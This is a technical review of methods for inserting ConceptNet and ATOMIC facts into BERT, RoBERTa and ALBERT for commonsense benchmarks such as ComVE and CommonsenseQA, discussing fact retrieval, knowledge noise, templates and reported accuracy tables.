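# Injecting knowledge-graph facts into BERT-style models for commonsense tasks, compared with exact inference

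## Background: commonsense tasks, knowledge graphs and pretrained encoders

Commonsense knowledge consists of ordinary facts about the world that most adults share and seldom state. Researchers test whether a computer program has any of it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. One benchmark pairs the statements "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge", and the program has to pick the one that makes no sense. To choose for the right reason, it needs to know the rough sizes of elephants, turkeys and fridges, and that a thing does not fit inside something smaller. But it could also choose correctly if it had learned only that people write about turkeys in fridges far more often than elephants in fridges.

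The older tradition in artificial intelligence writes commonsense facts down explicitly, nowadays often in a knowledge graph, and derives answers from them by applying rules. A newer one trains a neural network on large amounts of text and relies on whatever the network learns. From 2019 on, researchers tried to combine the two by giving facts from a knowledge graph to pretrained networks of the BERT family. This is called injection, whether the facts go into the model's input, its weights or a separate network. Input insertion is the form of injection that places the facts in the text the model reads.

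### Two benchmarks

The elephant example comes from ComVE (Commonsense Validation and Explanation), a 2020 contest in the SemEval series, where research teams compete on shared language tasks. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes three subtasks. In Subtask A, the system chooses which of two statements makes sense. In Subtask B, it gets only the nonsensical statement and picks the best of three reasons why it is nonsense. The options for the elephant are that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, that elephants and fridges are both usually white, and that an elephant cannot eat a fridge. In Subtask C, the system writes its own reason. Subtasks A and B are scored by accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, so random guessing earns about 50% on A and 33% on B.

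Paid crowd workers wrote the items. The organisers accepted only about 30% of submissions and ended up with 11,997: 10,000 for training, 997 for development and 1,000 for the final test. As prompts, they gave the writers sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday facts. For example, a writer who had read that restaurants provide food and hospitals provide medical care might write a pair about a crash victim going to one or the other for treatment. ConceptNet, the knowledge graph that top ComVE teams used, grew out of the same collection, so it may well contain the facts that prompted some items. Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in Subtask B. In the training data, words such as "not" and "cannot" are about three times as common in the correct reasons as in the wrong ones, and a model can exploit this without any commonsense knowledge. The gap shrinks to about 40%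 in the development and test data.

CommonsenseQA (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is more closely tied to ConceptNet, since its 12,247 multiple-choice questions were built directly from the graph. Each set of questions starts with a concept and three others that ConceptNet connects to it by the same relation. For example, river is connected to waterfall, bridge and valley by AtLocation. A crowd worker then wrote three questions about rivers, each with exactly one of the three as its answer. One question is where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet, and the answer is the bridge. The worker added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet under the same relation and one they invented, making five options in total. The measure is again accuracy, and guessing earns 20%.

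Under this recipe, four of the five options stand in the same relation to the question's main concept, so the fact behind a question cannot single out the answer. It can at most eliminate the option that the worker made up. For example, rivers have both bridges and waterfalls, so a model must also know that people get wet under a waterfall to choose between them. The workers never saw the relation, and their questions often strayed from it, as with a question about what audiences clap for that came from the AtLocation relation.

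Talmor and colleagues measured human accuracy at 88.9% on a sample of 100 questions. The best model they tried, BERT-large, reached 55.9%, but its accuracy rose to 92.3% when they replaced the hard wrong options with random concepts. The difficulty therefore lies largely in telling closely related concepts apart. The 33-point gap between BERT-large and humans made the benchmark an obvious target for methods that add outside knowledge.

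### Triples, ConceptNet and ATOMIC

A triple represents one fact as a head, a relation and a tail. For example, "A dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail). A knowledge graph is a large set of triples, with the heads and tails as nodes and the relations as labelled edges between them. Triples can share nodes, so a program can move from dog to tail and then to other facts about tails.

ConceptNet is the largest general commonsense graph. It began in 1999 with Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT Media Lab project that collected facts from visitors to a website. Later versions added dictionaries, some data from Wikipedia's infoboxes, and the output of word games designed to gather common knowledge. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with about 1.5 million English nodes and 36 core relations, including IsA, UsedFor, CapableOf, HasProperty and AtLocation.

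ConceptNet is usually said to have about 34 million edges. PyKEEN, a software library for machine learning on knowledge graphs, lists 34,074,917 for version 5.7, from 2019. That total covers all languages and overstates how much common sense ConceptNet contains. In version 5.5, 18.1 million of some 21 million edges came from the dictionary Wiktionary, while facts such as "a car is used for driving" came mostly from Open Mind Common Sense and from games that collected such facts. For the English part of version 5.6, after some cleaning, *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021) gives about 3.0 million triples over 1.08 million nodes, or fewer than three per node.

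Every ConceptNet edge also carries a weight. The project's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, shows the edge (example, UsedFor, explain) with a weight of 1.0. In a reply on the project's mailing list to Liu (2015), *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Speer explained that a fact gets a higher weight when several people contributed it or several sources contain it. The weight is therefore a rough measure of confidence based on repetition, and an obvious fact that only one volunteer entered doesn't get a higher weight for being obvious.

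ConceptNet's nodes are ordinary words and phrases, which can be ambiguous. For example, one node for "lead" covers both the metal and the act of leading. This makes it easy to match a word in a sentence to a node, but much harder to retrieve only the facts for the right sense. ConceptNet also has no core relation for comparing sizes, so it can't directly record that an elephant is bigger than a fridge. The closest it has is a triple such as (elephant, HasProperty, big), from which users must work out the comparison themselves.

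*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is a graph about events instead of things. Its 877,108 triples connect everyday events to their likely causes, effects and participants' traits through nine if-then relations. For example, if PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, PersonX wanted to be nice (xIntent), and PersonY will feel flattered (oReact) and want to return the compliment (oWant). Crowd workers wrote these inferences as free text for about 24,000 events. Other workers checked the inferences for a random subset of events and judged 86.2% of them valid. The nodes are phrases, and only about 47,000 of the 309,515 occur more than once, so they are harder to match to a new sentence than ConceptNet's mostly short entries.

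### Pretrained encoders

In this literature, an encoder is a Transformer network that takes in a whole text at once and outputs a vector, a list of numbers, for each piece of it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token's initial vector is the sum of three other vectors, called embeddings. The token embedding represents the word or fragment itself, the segment embedding marks whether it belongs to the first or second of two texts, such as a question and an answer, and the position embedding marks its place in the sequence. Without position embeddings the network would have no information about word order, so any method that inserts extra words into a sentence must assign them positions.

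The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. The core of each layer is self-attention, which lets every token's vector take up information from every other token's. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For each token, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one row per token, and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key vector, 64 in both BERT models. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, so the layer divides the scores by √dₖ to keep them moderate. Vaswani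 and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where training makes almost no progress.

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A token's new vector is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so the vector for "fridge" can include information from "elephant". Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results. To stop one token from attending to another, a model can set their score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. K-BERT, an insertion method from 2019, depends on this masking.

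BERT places a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input. The token does not represent a word, and in classification tasks its vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text.

BERT is trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, used 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. It picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another. Pretraining uses no labelled facts, but a network that has to fill the gap in "he put the milk back in the ..." does better if it has learned that milk is kept in fridges. The second stage, fine-tuning, adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of one task.

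For ComVE, Jon, Fajcik and colleagues (2020) at Brno University of Technology followed the standard method in *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4*. For Subtask A, they joined the two statements into one sequence with a separator token between them and fine-tuned a linear classifier on the CLS output. For Subtask B, they paired the statement with each of the three candidate reasons, ran the encoder on each pair, and compared the outputs. Input insertion changes only what goes into such a sequence. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, which limits how many facts can be inserted.

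BERT appeared in October 2018, in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, July 2019) kept the design of the larger BERT, with 355 million parameters, but dropped the training task about adjacent passages and trained for longer on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, September 2019) uses one set of weights for all its layers. Its biggest version has vectors four times as long as those of the larger BERT but only about 235 million parameters, although it trains about three times more slowly. All three models are small by later standards; GPT-2, also from 2019, had up to 1.5 billion parameters.

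The date of an injection result matters because more pretraining might have delivered the same gain over BERT. On RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese schoolchildren, accuracy rose from 72.0% with the larger BERT to 83.2% with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture and uses no knowledge graph. Few injection methods were measured against such improvements, since many papers compared their method with the plain encoder they started from.

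### Three approaches and one question

A system for ComVE or CommonsenseQA can get its knowledge in three ways. The oldest is to write down facts and rules and compute the answer from them. Cyc, a knowledge base that its builders have extended for decades, records common sense in predicate logic. Given the sizes of elephants and fridges and a rule about containers, such a system can derive that John cannot put an elephant in a fridge, and anyone can check the derivation. This is exact inference, in which every answer follows from the stored facts and rules. If a necessary fact or rule is missing, the system cannot answer.

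Another way is to fine-tune a pretrained model on the task and supply nothing else. Researchers test what such a model has stored by turning a triple into a sentence, hiding its head or tail, and having the model fill the gap. *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) reports that BERT recalls some kinds of fact reasonably well this way, particularly where each head has a single tail. However, BERT also predicts that birds have four legs, and it fails to distinguish "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when completing a sentence. Gaps like these are to be expected because people leave out what everyone knows, so the most obvious facts may be scarce in the text a model learns from.

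This is the argument for the remaining approach, a language model that receives facts from a graph. The encoder handles the wording, and the graph supplies facts that text leaves unstated. Early gains were modest. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, judged that knowledge sources had contributed little compared with the language models themselves. The sources helped more when training data was scarce, and otherwise mainly when the knowledge was known in advance to suit the task. CommonsenseQA is very well suited to ConceptNet because its questions were written from it, so a gain there is weak evidence of a gain on other benchmarks.

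Jon and colleagues, who used ALBERT without a knowledge graph for ComVE Subtasks A and B, wrote that the success of pretrained models had raised doubt over "whether knowledge bases and exact inference are necessary for commonsense understanding", or whether the models already have this ability built in. They also left open whether pretrained models reason at all or only match patterns from their training data. Injection uses a knowledge base but not exact inference. Once a fact is in the input, attention weighs it like any other tokens, and nothing guarantees that the answer will agree with it.

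## Finding and choosing the facts to insert

A system has to choose which facts to insert from the millions in the graph. Most injection systems match words in the sentence to nodes of the graph, fetch the edges of those nodes, filter out edges that look unhelpful, rank the rest and keep the top few. The first two steps are simple lookups, while the filtering and ranking determine whether the encoder gets a fact relevant to the question.

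### One sentence, from match to triples

*CN-HIT-IT.NLP at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which describes an entry in the ComVE contest, uses the sentence "all whales are small" to illustrate the problem. The fact that contradicts it is (whale, HasProperty, big).

Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly any English word can be found in ConceptNet, so matching rules out almost nothing. "All" and "are" are likely to match, along with "whales" and "small". Plurals complicate matching, because "whales" has its own node, with different edges from "whale".

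Fetching then returns everything attached to the matched nodes. ConceptNet's *whales* page, from version 5.8, lists 24 edges to English words and phrases, leaving aside the links to the root word. These are some of them:

| Relation | Tails listed for "whales" |
|---|---|
| HasProperty | very large; sophisticated in their use of acoustics |
| IsA | large marine mammals; mammals without legs; n't fish |
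| AtLocation | the ocean; the aquarium |
| HasA | bones; poor vision |
| CapableOf | swim; form pods |
| RelatedTo | harpoon; flipper; sea |

Only four of the 24 facts are about size. The best is (whales, HasProperty, very large), which directly contradicts the sentence. (whales, RelatedTo, harpoon) is useless here because RelatedTo means only that two terms are connected, and the encoder would have to infer how. Some edges are also damaged. For example, "n't fish" is presumably left over from a program splitting a sentence such as "whales aren't fish".

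A program that ignores parts of speech could also insert irrelevant facts. For example, ConceptNet's *small (n)* page covers the noun, as in "the small of the back", and has the edges (small, IsA, body part) and (small, PartOf, back). The program could insert either of them into a sentence about whales that uses "small" as an adjective.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with an example in which filtering and ranking leave two triples, (whale, HasProperty, big) and (whale, IsA, mammal). Even in this example, which they chose themselves, the second triple is irrelevant because mammals come in all sizes.

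### Filters in use

Zhang and colleagues look up only rare words. They take each word's frequency from a software library that scores it on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8, and skip every word that scores 4 or more (about ten or more occurrences per million words). This removes words such as "all", "are" and "small". They reason that an encoder has seen common words so often that it needs little extra information about them. But the rule handles only single words, so it would miss a concept like "revolving door", and it fails when the missing knowledge concerns a common word.

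They also query one relation at a time. They kept ten of ConceptNet's relations, dropping RelatedTo because it contains little common sense and CreatedBy because it has too few triples. For each relation they inserted between one and four triples per word, choosing the number that worked best on the development data. The ten relations' average scores were within 0.3 points of each other, with HasContext and Synonym slightly ahead. Synonym can plausibly help by explaining a rare word, as in (bipedal, Synonym, two footed). HasContext's slight lead is harder to explain. For a sentence about a family adopting a dinosaur, one of the triples it supplied was (dinosaur, HasContext, proscribed). The team's final entry, which came first in Subtask A, used only IsA and Synonym, so it would never have received (whale, HasProperty, big).

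The most common way to rank edges is by their ConceptNet weights. *KVL-BERT* (2020), a system for answering questions about images, sorts each word's facts by weight and inserts the top few right after the word. *ECNU-SenseMaker at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Zhao, Tao and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar approach to ComVE. For a statement about sugar and coffee, it keeps "sweetening coffee" and "sweet food" as neighbours of "sugar" and discards "carbohydrate", which has a low weight.

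That choice works for coffee, but in a statement about diets the system might need the "carbohydrate" fact, which would still have a low weight. On an older ConceptNet site, weights follow the number of contributors. For example, (yo yo, IsA, toy) has a weight of 19.39 with 95 contributors, and (apple, HasProperty, red) has 9.59 with 28. These weights don't depend on the sentence, so a system that ranks by weight alone gives a word the same facts wherever it occurs.

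*Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (Ma, Francis and colleagues, 2019) uses the context of multiple-choice questions to select facts. It keeps a triple only if one end matches the question and the other matches an answer option. A phrase matches when more than half its words appear in the text and, where ConceptNet records a part of speech, that agrees too. This rule removes the triples about harpoons and spines. But if a system had only the sentence "all whales are small" to match against, the rule would also discard (whale, HasProperty, big), because "big" is not in the sentence. Facts that contradict a false statement will often be discarded for the same reason.

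Text search offers another way to take the whole sentence into account. Wan and Huang (2020), in *KaLM at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, search ordinary text instead of a graph, looking for evidence sentences that contain the statement's keywords. Bauer and Bansal (2021), in *Identify, Align, and Integrate*, apply search to ATOMIC, whose nodes are phrases that seldom match a sentence exactly. They score candidates by tf-idf, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more influence. In its usual form, a word w in a text d has the weight

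tf-idf(w, d) = tf(w, d) × log(N / df(w))

where tf(w, d) is how often w occurs in d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df(w) is the number of texts that contain w. Bauer and Bansal search twice. The first search compares the question and a candidate answer together with all of ATOMIC and collects a pool of the best matches. The second ranks that pool against the candidate answer alone, so that the surviving fact relates to the answer and also fits the question. Word overlap is still a crude guide to relevance. For the whale sentence, a text about small whales would score higher than one saying that whales are enormous.

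Zhao and colleagues also let the system learn which neighbours matter. Alongside the inserted text, they run a graph encoder, a separate network that works on a piece of ConceptNet. For each matched word it samples a limited number of neighbours, favouring those with high edge weights, and then scores each neighbour j of word i by

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( f([W hᵢ ; W hⱼ]) )

hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the word and the neighbour, W is a learned matrix, the semicolon joins the two results end to end, and f turns them into a single number. Training on ComVE adjusts W and f so that neighbours which help to classify the statements get larger scores. The score is therefore closer to a measure of relevance than a fixed weight is. However, the formula contains only the vectors of graph nodes, so other words in the sentence can affect the score only where the sampled pieces of the graph connect. A later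 layer brings in the full sentence by combining the graph encoder's output with RoBERTa's.

### Knowledge noise

Knowledge noise is the loss of accuracy that occurs when inserted facts are irrelevant or distort the sentence. The simplest cause is that attention weights sum to 1, so inserted tokens reduce the weights of the original words. For example, three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If two irrelevant tokens that each score 1 are inserted, those weights drop to 0.45, 0.16 and 0.06, and the inserted tokens receive the remaining third. The encoder can learn to give such tokens low scores, but this requires training examples, and ComVE has only 10,000.

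Inserted words also break up the sentence, and an encoder pretrained on ordinary prose has rarely seen anything like "All whales has property big are small." The two statements in a ComVE pair usually share most of their words, and a fact about a shared word goes into both statements, where it often takes up attention without helping the model tell them apart.

K-BERT includes mechanisms to limit this damage, but Zhang and colleagues still considered noise a serious problem, particularly as the number of triples grows. Their own modified version also got worse when they inserted more triples or mixed several relations, which is why they settled for so few facts. Each additional triple raises both the chance of including the right one and the amount of noise, and Zhao and colleagues called balancing the two an open problem.

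### Which facts does the encoder lack?

Selecting facts would be easier if developers knew what the encoder was missing, since a fact that BERT has already learned can only add noise. In *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code*, Da and Kasai (2019) tested which attributes of everyday objects BERT captures. They used a dataset in which 123 people had described such objects, and kept 597 attributes, such as "made of cotton" and "is a toy". For each pair of object and attribute, they wrote a short sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton", and had BERT turn it into a vector. They then trained a simple classifier for each attribute to predict from the vector whether the attribute applies, leaving out one object at a time for testing. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted matches that were right with the share of true matches that the classifier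 found. F1 suits this data because most attributes apply to few objects.

BERT's median score across attributes was 82.7 out of 100, against 46.1 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. BERT did best on categories, with a median of 100 for attributes such as "is a bird of prey". It did worst on attributes the dataset calls encyclopedic, with a median of 76.2, and it failed to fully fit "is chewy", "has a strong smell" and "is American". Da and Kasai blame reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what everyone knows. Reporting bias can't explain all the failures, because BERT also failed on "is a toy", and people often write about toys.

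They then looked up whether ConceptNet had an edge between the object and the attribute. If it did, they added a vector for the relation type to BERT's vector. ConceptNet alone scored only 23.2 because it has no edge for most pairs, but adding it to BERT raised the median to 90.7. So the graph holds facts that this classifier could not get from BERT. The test is generous, however, because an edge between "shirt" and "cotton" nearly states the answer, and the program was given the exact two terms to look up.

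The gain was smaller on a real task, MCScript 2.0, which consists of short stories about everyday activities and questions with two possible answers. BERT scored 82.3%. Adding relation vectors for pairs of words that occur in the text and share an edge raised this to 83.1% with ConceptNet, 82.5% with ATOMIC, and 83.3% with both plus a third knowledge base, WebChild. Da and Kasai gained more by continuing BERT's pretraining on 44,000 items from the RACE reading exams, selected for mentioning attributes that BERT handled badly. This raised accuracy to 84.5%. A random selection of the same size gave 84.0%, so most of the gain came from the extra text and little from the targeting. Combining the selected text with all three knowledge bases gave 85.5%.

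### Matching the graph to the task

Bauer and Bansal study an earlier step, choosing a graph for a given task. They compared ATOMIC, ConceptNet and a graph they extracted from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, on three benchmarks. SocialIQA is based on ATOMIC events and has questions about social situations, each with three possible answers. PhysicalIQA gives a practical goal and two candidate ways to achieve it. They included MCScript 2.0 as a task with no obvious matching graph.

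Bauer and Bansal's procedure has three phases. In the first, they count how often a graph has a fact that links the question to an answer. Under strict rules, where no two answers may share a fact, ATOMIC had one for 77% of SocialIQA questions and ConceptNet for 66%. For PhysicalIQA, the figures were 24% for ATOMIC and 32% for ConceptNet, and for MCScript 2.0 both were 90%. In the second phase, they append the facts to each candidate answer, fine-tune BERT, and compare it with a BERT fine-tuned on the same questions without facts. In the third, they examine how the added facts change the model's predictions. They also judged by hand, for 100 question-answer pairs from each benchmark, whether the chosen fact was relevant to the gap in knowledge.

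The table gives accuracy in percent for the hand-checked extraction settings. "Training only" means the model received facts during training but not during testing.

| Benchmark and graph | No facts | Facts in training and test | Facts in training only | Relevant facts, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA, ATOMIC | 38.1 | 42.9 | 40.5 | 66% |
| SocialIQA, ConceptNet | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 18% |
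| PhysicalIQA, ATOMIC | 50.6 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 16% |
| PhysicalIQA, ConceptNet | 49.0 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 22% |
| MCScript 2.0, ATOMIC | 80.3 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 31% |
| MCScript 2.0, ConceptNet | 78.6 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 43% |

The first row fits the idea of matching very well. ATOMIC had the right fact two thirds of the time, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points when the model was given it. But that result covers only the 2% of SocialIQA questions for which all three answers had a fact of their own. Bauer and Bansal also trained the comparison model on only those questions, which is why it scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

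On PhysicalIQA, ConceptNet produced the largest gain in the table, 17.4 points, in the condition where the test contained no facts, even though it had the relevant fact only 22% of the time. The plain BERT it beat scored at chance on this two-way choice. Bauer and Bansal suggest that the facts added in training acted as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting the training questions too closely. If so, much of this gain has little to do with choosing the right fact. The gains on MCScript 2.0 don't track relevance either, since ConceptNet had relevant facts more often than ATOMIC but helped less.

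Loose selection clearly lowered accuracy in several cases. When Bauer and Bansal took any ConceptNet fact about a PhysicalIQA answer, whether or not it was linked to the question, and allowed answers to share facts, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 54.5%. Strictly chosen ConceptNet facts also lowered accuracy on SocialIQA, from 54.1% to 45.0%.

### When the benchmark comes from the graph

Ma and colleagues had already argued that whether injection works depends largely on how well the knowledge base matches the dataset. They used a BERT model with added layers for comparing answer options, and let it attend to vectors of the retrieved triples. They tested it on CommonsenseQA and on DREAM, a set of 10,197 questions about dialogues from English exams. About a third of the DREAM questions need common sense. They ran each model three times and averaged the results.

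On CommonsenseQA, ConceptNet triples raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.3%. On DREAM, test accuracy went from 69.8% to 69.6% with ConceptNet and to 70.1% with ATOMIC, neither a meaningful change. The contrast supports their argument, but DREAM would show a smaller gain in any case because most of its questions need no outside knowledge. For example, a three-point gain on a third of the questions would raise overall accuracy by only one point.

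Their breakdown by question type is only suggestive. On the 60 DREAM questions that required both common sense and summarising, ConceptNet raised accuracy by 8.3 points, or five questions. On the 54 that only required matching the wording of the dialogue, accuracy fell by 5.6 points, or three questions. This is about what one would expect from knowledge noise, but the samples are too small to establish it.

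Ma and colleagues also give an example of how the overlap between CommonsenseQA and ConceptNet affects retrieval. One question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the options are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York. Their program retrieved an AtLocation edge from "revolving door" to every option, and they note that this is the part of ConceptNet the question came from. These edges can't separate the options, since all five have one. The only triple that favours the correct answer is (bank, RelatedTo, security), and Zhang and colleagues discarded the RelatedTo relation as uninformative. The program also found (security, IsA, department), which spuriously supports the department store.

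The overlap between CommonsenseQA and ConceptNet doesn't give the model the answers, but it removes most of the difficulty of matching, because the question's main concept and most of the options are ConceptNet nodes with known edges between them. For questions from other sources, the concepts or the relevant edge may be missing from the graph, and the system then inserts whatever else it finds. The 3.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA is therefore best read as the benefit of ConceptNet when the relevant part of the graph is sure to exist. The same caution applies to ATOMIC on SocialIQA and, to a lesser extent, to ConceptNet on ComVE, whose writers took their prompts from Open Mind Common Sense.

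Three years later, some of the same researchers revisited these results in *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (Oltramari, Francis and colleagues, 2022). They kept the conclusion about overlap and also worried that models adapt to one dataset without learning to use commonsense knowledge on others. They turned to zero-shot evaluation, which tests a model on benchmarks it was not trained on.

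## Facts written as plain text, and facts trained into the weights

The simplest way to give an encoder the chosen triples is to write each one as a sentence and place it next to the question, which leaves the encoder's design unchanged. Alternatively, developers can train the encoder on such sentences beforehand, so that its weights hold the facts and the input contains only the question. Researchers tried both methods between 2019 and 2021, and sometimes combined them.

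### Turning triples into sentences

A template is a fixed sentence pattern for one relation. For example, "X is a Y" turns (puzzle, IsA, problem) into "puzzle is a problem". ConceptNet has only a few dozen relations, so one person can write all the templates. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Enhanced Commonsense Question Answering via Knowledge-to-Text Transformation*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2021) wrote templates by hand for 22 relations. For each answer option, they looked for paths of one or two edges between a concept in the question and a concept in the option, and wrote out every triple on those paths. The encoder then took the facts, the question and the option as one input sequence, and a classifier scored each option in the usual way.

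Template text is often clumsy. In Bian and colleagues' data, one path became "Hike in order to walk. Hike have subevent see beautiful views." They therefore tried rewriting the template sentences with a paraphrasing model, or replacing them with Wikipedia sentences containing the same concepts. For (silk, AtLocation, China), the template gave "Silk is located in China", the paraphraser gave "Silk is in China", and the Wikipedia search found a sentence about China being the largest silk producer. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA in percent. XLNet is another pretrained model from 2019.

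| Facts in the input | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 68.9 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Templates | 67.9 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Paraphrases | 67.2 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 65.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| All three together | 70.4 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

The clumsy templates beat both the paraphrases and the Wikipedia sentences with every encoder. Bian and colleagues suggest that simple, regular sentences are easier for a model to learn from. The paraphraser sometimes changed important words, and the Wikipedia sentences often contained irrelevant material. Longer paths also lowered accuracy, and with paths of up to three edges XLNet scored 68.6%, slightly worse than with no facts.

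They also replaced the ConceptNet facts with explanations that people had written for each question. Accuracy rose to 85.1% with XLNet, 84.7% with RoBERTa and 83.7% with ALBERT, and they concluded that existing methods used only a fraction of what outside knowledge could offer. This conclusion holds for XLNet and RoBERTa, but ALBERT, the strongest encoder, had already reached 83.3% with ConceptNet, so the human explanations added only 0.4 points. On three other benchmarks, which do not come from ConceptNet, template facts raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

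Developers can now ask a language model to write the sentences, but the model can introduce a new kind of error by changing a fact's meaning. *OMNIA* (2026) reports a test on 500 candidate triples that could be true or false. When the prompt only asked the model to turn each triple into a sentence, it changed the meaning of 8% of them. A longer prompt that told the model to restate each triple without correcting or negating it eliminated these errors.

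The exact notation matters less than one might expect. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six large models the same triples in seven formats, from prose to machine formats such as RDF/XML. On questions that need a single triple, the best and worst formats were 23 points of F1 apart, and the gap depended on whether the format spelled out the relation's name in readable words. On questions that need three triples, the gap was under 4 points, although those questions came from a different benchmark.

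### Four ways to combine several facts

A system usually has several facts for each option and has to combine them into one score. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?*, compared four ways of doing this. Suppose a question Q has n options, a₁ to aₙ, and the system has found m facts for each, where Kᵢⱼ is the j-th fact for option i. The encoder's input is Kᵢⱼ, a separator token, and then Q with aᵢ. The vector cᵢⱼ is the CLS output for that input, and v and u are vectors of learned weights.

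| Method | What the encoder reads | Score of option i | Encoder passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concat | all m facts for option i at once, giving one vector cᵢ | v · cᵢ | n |
| Parallel-max | one fact at a time | maxⱼ (v · cᵢⱼ) | n × m |
| Simple sum | one fact at a time | v · Σⱼ cᵢⱼ | n × m |
| Weighted sum | one fact at a time | v · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(u · cᵢⱼ) | n × m |

Mitra and colleagues used ten facts per option, so a question with three options takes 3 passes with concat and 30 with any of the others. Concat is also the only method in which the encoder can attend across facts. That helps when an answer depends on combining two facts, but it puts irrelevant facts in the same sequence as the useful one.

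The other three differ in how far a single good fact can decide the answer. If three facts score 3, 1 and 0 for one option and 2, 2 and 2 for another, parallel-max picks the first option, 3 to 2. The simple sum is equivalent to adding the separate scores, so it picks the second option, 6 to 4. Mitra and colleagues also tried a version of the weighted sum that uses the same weights for u and v. It gives the first option's facts weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and that option wins by about 2.65 to 2. The weighted sum behaves like a softened maximum, in which a strong fact dominates but the others still have some influence.

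Mitra and colleagues judged the weighted sum the best of the four methods, but the evidence for this is weak. It beat the simple sum by more than half a point in only one of six comparisons, which covered three benchmarks, each with and without extra pretraining. Concat was the best method in one of the six, but it was nearly five points behind the others on PhysicalIQA when the encoder had no extra pretraining.

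### Reading the facts, studying them, or both

Their open-book strategy puts the facts in the encoder's input during both training and testing. In the revision strategy, the encoder continues its pretraining on the knowledge source, then answers the questions without any facts in its input. The third strategy combines the two.

They tested these on SocialIQA, PhysicalIQA and Abductive NLI (aNLI). In aNLI, the model reads two observations and chooses which of two hypotheses better explains how one led to the other. For example, Dotty was grumpy and later felt much better, and the hypotheses are that she ate something bad or that she called some friends to chat. The table gives BERT's validation accuracy in percent, using the best combination method for each cell.

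| Benchmark | Facts in the input | Extra pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 73.89 | 72.65 | 75.13 |
| PhysicalIQA | 72.58 | 74.53 | 76.82 |
| SocialIQA | 70.22 | 69.45 | 69.29 |

Combining the two methods worked best on aNLI and PhysicalIQA, but on SocialIQA it did worse than supplying the facts as text alone. The likely reason is the text the encoder was trained on. For PhysicalIQA, that was WikiHow, which consists of connected prose. For SocialIQA, it was isolated sentences that Mitra and colleagues generated from ATOMIC by replacing PersonX and PersonY with gender-neutral names and having BERT fill any blanks. Part of BERT's pretraining is predicting whether one passage follows another, which it can't learn from unconnected sentences.

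They then compared their best systems with the plain encoders on the test sets, again in percent.

| Benchmark | BERT | BERT with facts | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 66.75 | 74.96 | 83.91 | 84.18 |
| PhysicalIQA | 69.23 | 72.28 | 79.40 | 78.24 |
| SocialIQA | 64.50 | 67.22 | 76.74 | 78.00 |

BERT gained between 2.7 and 8.2 points from the retrieved text. RoBERTa gained 0.3 points on aNLI and 1.3 on SocialIQA, but lost 1.2 on PhysicalIQA. Mitra and colleagues think that the text distracted RoBERTa from more useful knowledge it had learned in pretraining. They give only one figure per configuration, so a change of about a point could partly be chance. Plain RoBERTa beat BERT with facts by 7 to 10 points on every benchmark, so in 2019 changing the encoder improved accuracy more than adding a knowledge source did.

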